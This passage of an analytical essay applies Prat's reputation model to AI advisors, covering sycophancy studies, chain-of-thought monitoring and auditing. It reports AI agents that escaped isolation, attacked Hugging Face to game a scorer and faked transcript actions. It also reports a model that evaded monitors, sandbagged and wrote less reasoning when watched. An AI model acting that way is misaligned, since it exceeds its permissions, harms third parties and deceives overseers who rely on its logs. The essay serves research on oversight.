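Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answered only for results felt freer to experiment and so learned what worked. Averaged over the whole season, the difference between individuals in these two groups was small and only just statistically significant, and individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

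Some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from feedback. Its members received accuracy scores about three times a month. Members of the process group learned how events turned out, but did not see a detailed breakdown of their own accuracy until the season ended. The study also compared the groups on accuracy, which the process group had been free to ignore.

In a separate comparison, Chang and colleagues looked at forecasters who answered to nobody. The average forecast in this group scored 0.411, much worse than in any group in the table. However, these forecasters had joined the tournament by a different route and had no training, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched.

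Judging advisors by how well they explain themselves can mislead. The process group wrote the most persuasive justifications but made the least accurate forecasts, and ranking all three groups by persuasiveness would have exactly reversed their order of accuracy. Readers still gained more often from the process group's justifications, because they changed their forecasts more often after reading them. When readers did change a forecast, they became more accurate 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the justification.

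### Care and candour

In most of these experiments, researchers study how carefully people think. A participant who has thought harder about a stranger's attitudes usually has no reason to hide her conclusion, because neither answer would make her look more competent. Prat treats the quality of the doctor's evidence as fixed and asks whether she will act on it. Having to explain herself could make a doctor both more careful and less candid.

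In the original example of the 80 doctors, 50 patients get the right treatment if the head of department sees only results, and 40 if he also sees the recommendations. Now suppose he asks the doctors to explain their recommendations, which means he has to learn what they recommended, and this makes the good doctors read the scans more carefully.

If the extra care cuts their error rate with patients who do not need the procedure from 1/2 to 2/5, conforming is still better for their reputations, and the number of patients who get the right treatment stays at 40. If it cuts the error rate to 1/4, the doctors can remain honest and 55 patients get the right treatment, more than when he saw only results. Asking for explanations is worthwhile in this example only if it makes the good doctors much better at recognising the patients who don't need the procedure.

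The forecasting tournament could not have revealed this problem. The raters read the justifications without the forecasters' names or probabilities, so they did not know who the advisor was and had at most a hint of the action. The questions were also too varied for any single answer to mark someone as an able forecaster.

Lerner and Tetlock's finding about known audiences is closer to the behaviour of a yes-man than to Prat's conformism, which it resembles more on the surface. The head of department can deal with a yes-man by concealing his opinion of the patient, but this doesn't work with Prat's doctor, because she conforms to what she already knows about able doctors.

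### Referees whose reports appear in print

Academic journals rely on referees to advise editors on whether to publish a paper. In a trial that ended in 2017, five Elsevier journals published referees' reports alongside accepted articles. One journal began in 2012 and the other four in November 2014. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from before and during the trial, and checked the results against five similar journals that had not taken part.

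Bravo and colleagues found that publishing referees' reports had no significant overall effect on referees' willingness to review, their speed or their recommendations, after allowing for trends over time. The tone of the reports hardly changed either. The share of referees who agreed to review did fall from 43.6 to 30.9 per cent, and the average report took 30 days instead of 28, but willingness to review had also fallen at the comparison journals.

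Referees who were not professors and had no doctorate, and so were probably younger or worked outside universities, did respond. They became more willing to review and recommended more favourable decisions. Bravo and colleagues call the effects minor, though their estimates imply that the odds of a more favourable recommendation from this group nearly doubled relative to professors. This fits the idea that people with less established reputations react more to an audience. The study did not measure whether referees judged papers correctly, so we don't know whether the more favourable recommendations were better or worse.

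It also put their reputations at little risk. The editor had always read the reports and known who wrote them, so publication only added outside readers, and most referees stayed anonymous to those readers. Only 8.1 per cent agreed to be named, and they tended to have written favourable reviews. Referees who persuaded the editor to reject a paper faced even less risk, because the journals published reports only for accepted articles.

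### Workers who turned down good advice

The field experiment in Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026) comes much closer to Prat's question, because it holds the evaluator's knowledge of results fixed and varies only what else she sees. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred photographs. (One later withdrew their data.) For each photograph, a worker chose one of 16 categories and then saw an AI model's recommendation, which she knew was right 85 per cent of the time. If the recommendation differed from her answer, she could keep her answer or switch.

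The workers earned $10 and knew that 30 per cent of them would be invited back for twice the pay, based partly on scores from a human-resources specialist. A randomly chosen 150 knew that the specialist would see only how often their final answers were right. The other 299 knew that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist would score them on how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same task, with the same help.

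| | Specialist sees accuracy | Specialist sees accuracy and use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Right in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the falls in switching and final accuracy are statistically significant. Workers whose use of AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but they were no more accurate and no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog got similar results by taking the other group's choices and cancelling 14 per cent of the switches at random. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

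The workers expected the specialist to mark them down for relying on AI, perhaps because they did the same when rating others. Almog later asked 93 of those he had rehired to score profiles of other workers, and paid them more if the people they rated highly did well in the next session. They added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of AI use, so three accepted recommendations lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some penalty may be reasonable, since a worker who reaches the same accuracy while accepting fewer recommendations is probably a better judge of photographs. But everyone would have the AI's help again in the next session, and the profiles already showed how accurate each worker was with it.

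Almog's model shows how a penalty of this size could distort a worker's choices. Suppose she thinks the AI is 85 per cent likely to be right. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85 per cent sure of her own. If she expects each switch to hurt her 0.36 times as much as a wrong answer, she will switch only when she is less than 85 − 36, or 49, per cent sure. Between 49 and 85 per cent, she keeps her own answer even though she knows the AI's is more likely to be right. She resembles Prat's doctor, who ignores useful evidence because acting on it would make her look less able.

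About half of the workers whose AI use was visible also knew that Almog had assured the specialist of their strong record on Upwork. He expected this to make them less anxious, but they behaved like the other half. To find out what workers feared, he let all of them choose a compliment for their public feedback. Only 11.9 per cent of those whose AI use was private chose one about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8 per cent of those who believed the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average. In a separate online experiment, Almog (2025) found that worries about how others saw them made people disregard AI advice, and do worse, even when those opinions did not affect their pay.

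This is evidence against showing an evaluator how advisors reach their answers, but only in the form Almog used. The specialist saw a percentage without an explanation, so a worker could not tell her that she had switched because the photographs were too blurred to make out. An interview of the kind psychologists use would have let the worker explain this.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Explanations can mislead when the listener knows much less than the advisor. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people who expect all their words to be made public "may massage the truth". For example, head teachers may write bland reports if they know that parents will read them. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, calls this the deception argument, in which the expert acts as she would have anyway and then invents a reason that the public will accept.

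Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because an expert who has to justify herself to non-experts may stop doing things she cannot justify to them, even when she is right. He calls this the epistemic intrusion argument. If O'Neill is right, hospital patients get the same treatment as before but the head of department learns little from the written reasons about how the doctor decides, whereas if Nguyen is right, the treatment gets worse too. Doctors in the model by Kuvalekar and colleagues behave as he predicts when they rely too much on test results because a court could check them.

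One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it based its ratings mainly on overhead, the money a charity spends on its own staff and administration. Donors can easily understand this figure, but few can tell whether a charity's programmes work. Charities cut overhead to get better ratings, and he reports that some ended up with too few staff to do their work properly.

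The best reply is that experts whom nobody questions can be biased, careless or corrupt. Privacy lets a doctor rely on her intuition, but it also lets her hide a financial interest in the procedure. Nguyen accepts this. He thinks close scrutiny is justified when the experts are likely to be corrupt and the people watching them are careful and well-intentioned, and that it does most harm when skilled, honest experts answer to people who don't understand the work. He offers no general solution and thinks a compromise has to be found in each case.

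Whether a hospital should ask its doctors to justify their recommendations depends partly on how many of them are biased. Suppose that test results alone point to the right treatment for 70 per cent of patients, and that a good doctor who also uses what she notices at the bedside is right 80 per cent of the time. A biased doctor recommends the procedure to everyone and is right 50 per cent of the time. If a board of laypeople demands a justification it can follow, both doctors will stick to the test results and be right 70 per cent of the time. If one doctor in five is biased, the hospital does better not to ask for a justification, because its doctors will then be right 74 per cent of the time. Asking gives better results once more than a third are biased.

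The hospital may not have to choose if it can count results. Over enough patients, a doctor who is right half the time will stand out from one who is right 80 per cent of the time, and neither has to explain their reasoning. Counting results works less well for a health reform whose effects will take ten years to appear, or for a doctor who sees only a few such patients a year.

Other experts could read the reasons instead of the public. Nguyen expects this to reduce the harm, though not eliminate it, because specialists can follow much that laypeople cannot. But specialists also have firmer ideas about what an able doctor would say, and their opinion probably matters more to the doctor's career than the opinion of any layperson on the board.

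## Does the argument apply to AI advisors?

Prat's argument can apply to an AI system that advises on patients, even though the system has no contract for the head of department to renew and may not care what anyone thinks of it. The argument applies if four conditions hold. Something must reward answers that make the system look able, and whoever controls the reward must see the answers. Some answers must make the system look more able than others. The system must also sometimes be able to give an answer that its evidence does not support.

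### What takes the place of a career

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to answer questions, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by having people or other AI models score the answers it writes. The developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If graders prefer answers that sound expert, training will produce more of them, even when those answers are wrong. This has the same effect on the model's advice as ambition has on a doctor's, even if the model has no ambition.

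Selection can do the same, because developers release the versions of a model that test well and customers decide which to keep using. A version whose answers seem competent will get more work than one whose answers don't, even if neither ever changes. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) applies a reputation model in Holmström's tradition to AI agents competing for jobs from clients who judge them by benchmark scores and past work.

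Customers may reward an AI advisor for flattering them rather than for giving good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Some used a sycophantic version, which tended to agree with them and flatter them. They trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would return, although it made them less willing to repair the conflict. Like a private physician's patients, these users both received the advice and evaluated it, so nobody could have hidden the answers from the evaluators.

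Unlike the head of department, a developer can decide in advance what the reward will depend on and write that rule into the training program. This is close to the contract Holmström assumed. For example, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

On the other hand, a grader may be easier to fool than the head of department. He knows that doctors conform, so he stops treating their recommendations as evidence of ability. A grading model with fixed standards gives the same high score no matter how many systems have learned to earn it, so the reward for pretending never falls.

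### Grading the answer or the result

Different ways of grading an AI system correspond to different kinds of transparency in Prat's model.

| How the grader works | What the grader sees |
|---|---|
| Rates the text of an answer without checking it | The action |
| Rates the answer beside the known result | The action and the consequence |
| Counts only whether code passed its tests or a forecast came true | The consequence |

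Suppose AI systems replace the radiologists in the earlier example, where half were right 90 per cent of the time and half 70 per cent, and a third of patients had a fracture. A grader who knew every result could safely read the systems' reports.

Suppose the grader reads only the reports. The good systems report "no fracture" for 63 per cent of patients and the weak ones for 57 per cent, because most patients have no fracture and weak systems raise more false alarms. A grader who knows this will think a system 53 per cent likely to be good if it reports no fracture, and 46 per cent if it reports one. A system whose evidence points to a fracture would be right two-thirds of the time if it reported one, but it gets a higher score by reporting no fracture. If training teaches every system to do this, accuracy falls from 80 to 67 per cent and no fractures are reported.

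The grader would have to check at least 40 per cent of the results for honest reports to score best, which is close to the 48 per cent that the head of department needed in the earlier example.

Grading by results avoids this problem. A model that earns a point whenever its code passes the tests gains nothing from code that merely looks expert, although it may gain from code that passes the tests but does the job badly. Grading by results can also encourage bluffing. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model scores better by guessing even when its chance of being right is one in ten. A large enough penalty for wrong answers would fix this. But much of the advice people want from chatbots, such as whether to leave a job, has no result a developer could check.

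If a grader knows the result, the developer can reward correct answers, and it does not matter that the grader also saw what the system said. Prat's problem arises when someone uses the answers to judge how capable the system is, as a hospital would before buying it. Even if two systems are right equally often, the hospital may reject the one that made a mistake good systems rarely make.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

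In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

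Selection did not catch the problem. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began restoring the old version the following Monday.

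OpenAI said in its first post on the episode that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who rate an answer as they read it have seen the action but not the consequence. For example, a user who gives a thumbs-up to advice about a quarrel with her sister does not yet know how her sister will react.

### How often AI systems give in

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises several measurements from 2025. In one study of medical and mathematical questions, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent. The larger figure includes cases in which a user's objection led the model to the right answer, and a good advisor should sometimes change its mind. In another study, users stated a wrong belief, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7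 per cent of the time on average.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. An AI model played a stubborn user with a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user raised a new objection after every reply, until the tested model asserted the false belief or the conversation reached 25 turns. One hundred conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and another hundred with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each commercial model gave in.

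| | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

(The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which a model never gave the correct answer to begin with.)

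The models' position weakened after 44 per cent of the emotional appeals and 20 per cent of the appeals to logic, most of which were fallacies. The models therefore did not seem to be responding mainly to better arguments.

The experiment also shows that an AI system can give an answer its own evidence does not support. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. When one of these gave in, its reasoning still included the correct position 50 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's written reasoning called agreement a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. The written reasoning may not fully explain how a model reached its answer, but it shows that the correct answer was available.

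Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so these rates do not show how often people get sycophantic advice. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88 per cent of a sample of its verdicts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy in such tests changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking whether people would agree with them.

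### Do the graders cause it?

If sycophancy comes from graders who like agreeable answers, it should rise when developers start training on what graders prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. It measured sycophancy in three ways, for nine comparisons in all. Training on preferences between answers increased sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers.

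No grader scores the model's answers during imitation, so changing what graders see could not directly prevent what the model learns at that stage. But graders may have influenced it indirectly, because many of the examples came from other AI models that developers had trained on preferences. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers graders preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. The results may not hold for larger commercial models.

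Prat's result gives an advisor a reason to be honest only about questions whose results affect its reward. It does not predict how a model trained on mathematics will behave when someone asks it about politics. In a model called OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference training and by another 11.7 in the final stage, which used rewards for answers that a program can verify. The second increase seems to count against the idea that developers should grade by results, but the opinion test asked about politics, philosophy and research on language, where a program could not verify which opinion was right.

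### Yes-men and conformists

Tests of sycophancy mostly measure whether a model gives in to the user's view. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains the same behaviour in workers whose employers evaluate them subjectively. According to *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, this happens because a boss who will never learn the right answer can only reward a worker for coming close to her own rough estimate.

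Suppose a doctor tries to match her head of department's estimate of how long a patient will need in hospital. Her examination suggests 14 days, and a rumour puts his estimate at 20. If her examination, his estimate and the rumour are all equally prone to error, her best guess at his estimate is 18 days, so she reports 18. She would report 14 if she had heard nothing about his view, and 20 if he had told her his estimate. Chatbot users often tell the chatbot their own view by including it in the question.

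Prendergast saw a trade-off between effort and honesty, but *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) showed that a well-designed contract can produce both. If that is right, developers may be able to reduce sycophancy by designing better rewards, which they can do more freely than most employers.

A yes-man gives different advice to people with different opinions, while Prat's doctor recommends the procedure whatever anyone else thinks about the patient. A developer could discourage yes-men by hiding the user's opinion from the graders, or by training the model to give the same answer to users who disagree with each other. Neither method would discourage Prat's kind of conformism, in which an advisor gives the answer expected of an able advisor, whatever its own evidence. A system that always did this could get a perfect score on a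 test that varies only the user's opinion.

### Is there evidence of Prat's conformism?

The most likely sign of Prat's mechanism in AI systems is overconfidence. Suppose that good systems have enough evidence to be certain about 60 per cent of questions and weak ones about 20 per cent. If half of all systems are good and they all express their confidence honestly, a grader who only reads the answers should think a system is 75 per cent likely to be good when it sounds certain and 33 per cent likely when it hedges. Training on this grader's scores would teach both kinds of system to sound certain about everything. A grader who checked the results would catch some of the confident mistakes. *The Confidence Game* (2026) is about strategic miscalibration, or misleading statements of confidence, when people delegate to AI. But an overconfident answer doesn't prove that Prat's mechanism is the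 cause, because the model may be bad at estimating how likely it is to be right.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) offers the closest theory, applying a model of reputation to the training of chatbots. A person compares two chatbots' answers and picks one. One chatbot has access to the right answer and the other is guessing. The chatbots' rewards depend only on the person's choice.

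Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the person has a rough estimate that is never off by more than 25, so he can rule out any answer further than that from his estimate. A guess of 50 will seem plausible to him half of the time, and a guess of 100 only a quarter of the time. If he tosses a coin whenever both answers seem plausible, the guessing chatbot does best by always answering 50. This resembles Prat's conformism more closely than anything in the tests of sycophancy does, because the chatbot favours a conventional answer without information about what this particular person thinks.

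The person can prevent this by favouring surprising answers when both seem plausible. He would have to pick a plausible answer of 100 about 83 per cent of the time and a plausible answer of 50 about 42 per cent of the time. The guessing chatbot then gains nothing by staying near the middle, the informed one does best by answering truthfully, and the person picks the informed one 79 per cent of the time. Hörner and Onuchic find that the guessing chatbot may still favour safe answers if right answers cluster near the middle or if it starts with the better reputation.

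They do not show that real graders favour surprising answers, and the evidence that people like agreeable answers suggests many graders don't. Their solution also requires the person to choose between the answers. If he instead scores each chatbot by how likely it is to be informed, two equally credible answers must get the same score, and the chatbots again benefit from guessing near the middle.

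Their theory does not test condition (4), because nobody in it checks the results. In the basic version, the informed chatbot also knows the answer for certain, so it never has to decide whether to follow imperfect evidence. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models, with 39,569 recorded messages, but it studies honesty when the advisor and the recipient want different things, as when a device maker pays a doctor. No published study appears to have tested Prat's condition on AI systems.

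Such a test looks feasible. A developer could give several copies of a model questions like the hospital's, where good systems are much better than weak ones at recognising one kind of patient. Graders would reward each copy according to how able it seemed. Some graders would see its answers and their results, and others would see only how often it was right. No user would express an opinion, so agreement with a user could not explain any difference between the two groups of copies. If Prat's argument applies, the copies whose answers the graders could see would ignore their own evidence and recommend the procedure too often. The difference between the groups should disappear when ability helps equally with both kinds of patient.

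## What should be recorded of an AI advisor's reasoning, and who should see it?

Many AI models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model advising on a patient might list the findings on the scan, compare the two treatments and settle on one. This text is the closest thing an AI advisor has to a doctor's case notes. The model's developer, or the hospital that uses it, can log the text, let auditors read the log, and show the text to the people who receive the advice. The developer can also let the text affect the scores it uses to train the model.

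A developer can make each of these four decisions separately, though people who want AI systems to show their reasoning often treat them as one. For example, a developer could keep the full reasoning for ten years without showing users any of it, or show it all to users but not to a grader.

### Which of these decisions Prat's argument affects

Prat's argument gives no reason against keeping a log. If nobody who trains, buys or chooses the model judges it by the log, the model gains nothing from reasoning that looks expert. Logs can contain patients' private details and might help competitors copy the model, but a developer can deal with those risks by controlling who reads the logs.

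Auditors are closer to being evaluators, because a developer may change or withhold a model after reading their report. This puts pressure on the model's reasoning, which auditors can limit by using the reasoning to find out what the model did and then judging the model on its actions.

Prat's argument is relevant to training scores. Suppose that 80 AI systems replace the doctors in the original example, and that each chain of thought is a complete and honest record of the system's evidence. The head of department can then read each system's signal, so its recommendation no longer affects his opinion of its ability. A system whose signal favours the conservative treatment gains nothing by recommending the procedure. Fifty patients can get the right treatment, as they did when he saw only results, and he can also identify the 10 bad systems that missed a patient who needed the procedure.

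An honest record of the evidence would therefore be better than secrecy. A doctor cannot offer one, because the head cannot check her account of what she saw in the scans. A model's chain of thought might come closer to such a record, but only while nobody rewards the model for how its reasoning looks. Once graders score the visible reasoning, it becomes another action in Prat's sense, and the scoring can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

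The argument also applies when users choose between AI advisors by how persuasive they find the reasoning. As in the forecasting tournament, the advisor with the most persuasive reasoning may not give the most accurate advice. A developer can exclude users' opinions of the reasoning from its training scores, but it cannot stop users from switching to a competitor whose reasoning they find more persuasive.

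### What the reasoning leaves out

A log is more useful when it contains more of the advisor's real reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so they look for signs of a mismatch. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasons each time. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

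In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether two models' chains of thought faithfully reported what influenced their answers. The models answered test questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, as the Brazilian magazine Exame recounts in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this almost every time, but they rarely mentioned the hint and often wrote a false justification instead.

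An explanation can leave out a hint without inventing a reason. Exame also reports an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. If the same were true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed the hint test in 75 of every 100 explanations, fewer than 38 of those 75 would also fail the other measures.

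An auditor may not need a faithful record if the log still reveals misconduct. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict things that matter about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Suppose a doctor's notes omit a lunch with a drug company that influenced her, but include her calculation of a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who reads the notes can still protect the patient. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research on the reverse case, in which models appeared faithful but remained hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

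### Newer models are harder to read

Researchers can estimate how far to trust a log by testing whether a model can alter its reasoning text on request. In one test, they ask a genetics question and tell the model not to use the word "chromosome" while it reasons. The results in March 2026 were reassuring, with most of the 13 or more models in a study by OpenAI and several universities complying less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times.

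By September the results had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had tested on more than 13,000 such tasks. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the March study, which reported some of its results for much longer texts, which are harder to control. But text length does not explain the difference between the three models in the September test, because OpenAI compared them at the same length.

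OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model's monitorability has decreased. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do but provide little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks.

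A model that behaves better may therefore leave a less informative log. According to Financial Express, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of commands to software tools, with no written reasoning. A developer that kept only the reasoning would have missed those attacks, so it needs to record actions as well. In some cases, Astra also wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring the text.

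The decline may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured two abilities that should make models harder to monitor: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and training on text from other models could each improve the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In the March study, however, one type of reinforcement learning had sharply reduced models' control over their reasoning, so reassuring results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

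Developers have some choice over how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor. OpenAI found earlier that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and is then easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power. But a developer that accepts the extra computing could lose customers to one that does not. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers worried about Astra's design for this reason. They were less concerned about the readability of Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard.

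### Reading the reasoning can mislead an auditor

An auditor who believes a plausible but false explanation can do worse than one who sees only the actions. The UK's AI Security Institute found a possible example in a simulated security exercise, where the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought.

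Exame, which describes the test, notes that OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or report how many records the comparison used. The institute points out that two models from the same family may miss the same problems, so the result may not apply to human auditors or to a monitor from another company. In other research, reading the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. It would be sensible for one auditor to judge the actions before anyone reads the model's explanation for them.

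### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face logs

The best case for keeping logs comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

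A record of actions would have shown that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Their reasoning helped METR work out why. Many of the agents had impossible exercises, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In their reasoning, they also acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Clearer instructions might prevent an attack caused by a misunderstanding, but they would do less to stop agents that knew the limits and ignored them.

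The logs were not fully reliable. Agents had faked actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. The agents expected the scorer to check their recorded actions for cheating, but it did not. They showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, although a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read those too.

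METR is not sure why the agents didn't alter their reasoning. It suggests that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them. That would fit Prat's argument, since the agents tried to falsify the part of the record they expected to be judged on. METR also suggests that the agents may have relied on what they had read about how such scorers usually work. One incident is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

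Developers can also use logs to test new safeguards on past incidents. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it designed the system, so the next incident may be harder to catch.

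Reading logs costs far more than storing them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly because they had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts. They describe those agents as often unreliable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that continuous monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

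### Auditors have reputations too

An auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to criticise it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. A rule that gave auditors access even if the developer disliked their last report would reduce the problem.

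Auditors and the public also don't need to see the same things. METR's confidential report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR publish 30 and paraphrase others. Readers of the public report therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the rest, but that is better than trusting OpenAI's alone.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR, assess its systems from the inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms for another of the four, Apollo Research, which will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other claims, the claim that reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a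 finding is unfavourable. The evaluators may explain how the removals affect their conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Restrictions on access can also affect what auditors find. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process OpenAI's full chains of thought only with the company's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

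### The temptation to train on the logs

A developer that keeps logs faces the same temptation as the head of department who promised not to read the recommendations. Suppose a hospital complains that an AI advisor recommends too many unnecessary procedures, and the logs contain the faulty reasoning behind them. Training the model to avoid such reasoning may look like the quickest fix. The model would look better immediately, but the damage to the logs might not show until an auditor next needs them.

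Prat's doctors conform unless they believe the promise beforehand, whereas training affects an AI model only through the scores it actually receives. It therefore matters more that the developer keeps its promise than that the model believes it. Auditors and customers still need to be convinced, because they cannot tell how far to trust a chain of thought unless they know what the developer trained on.

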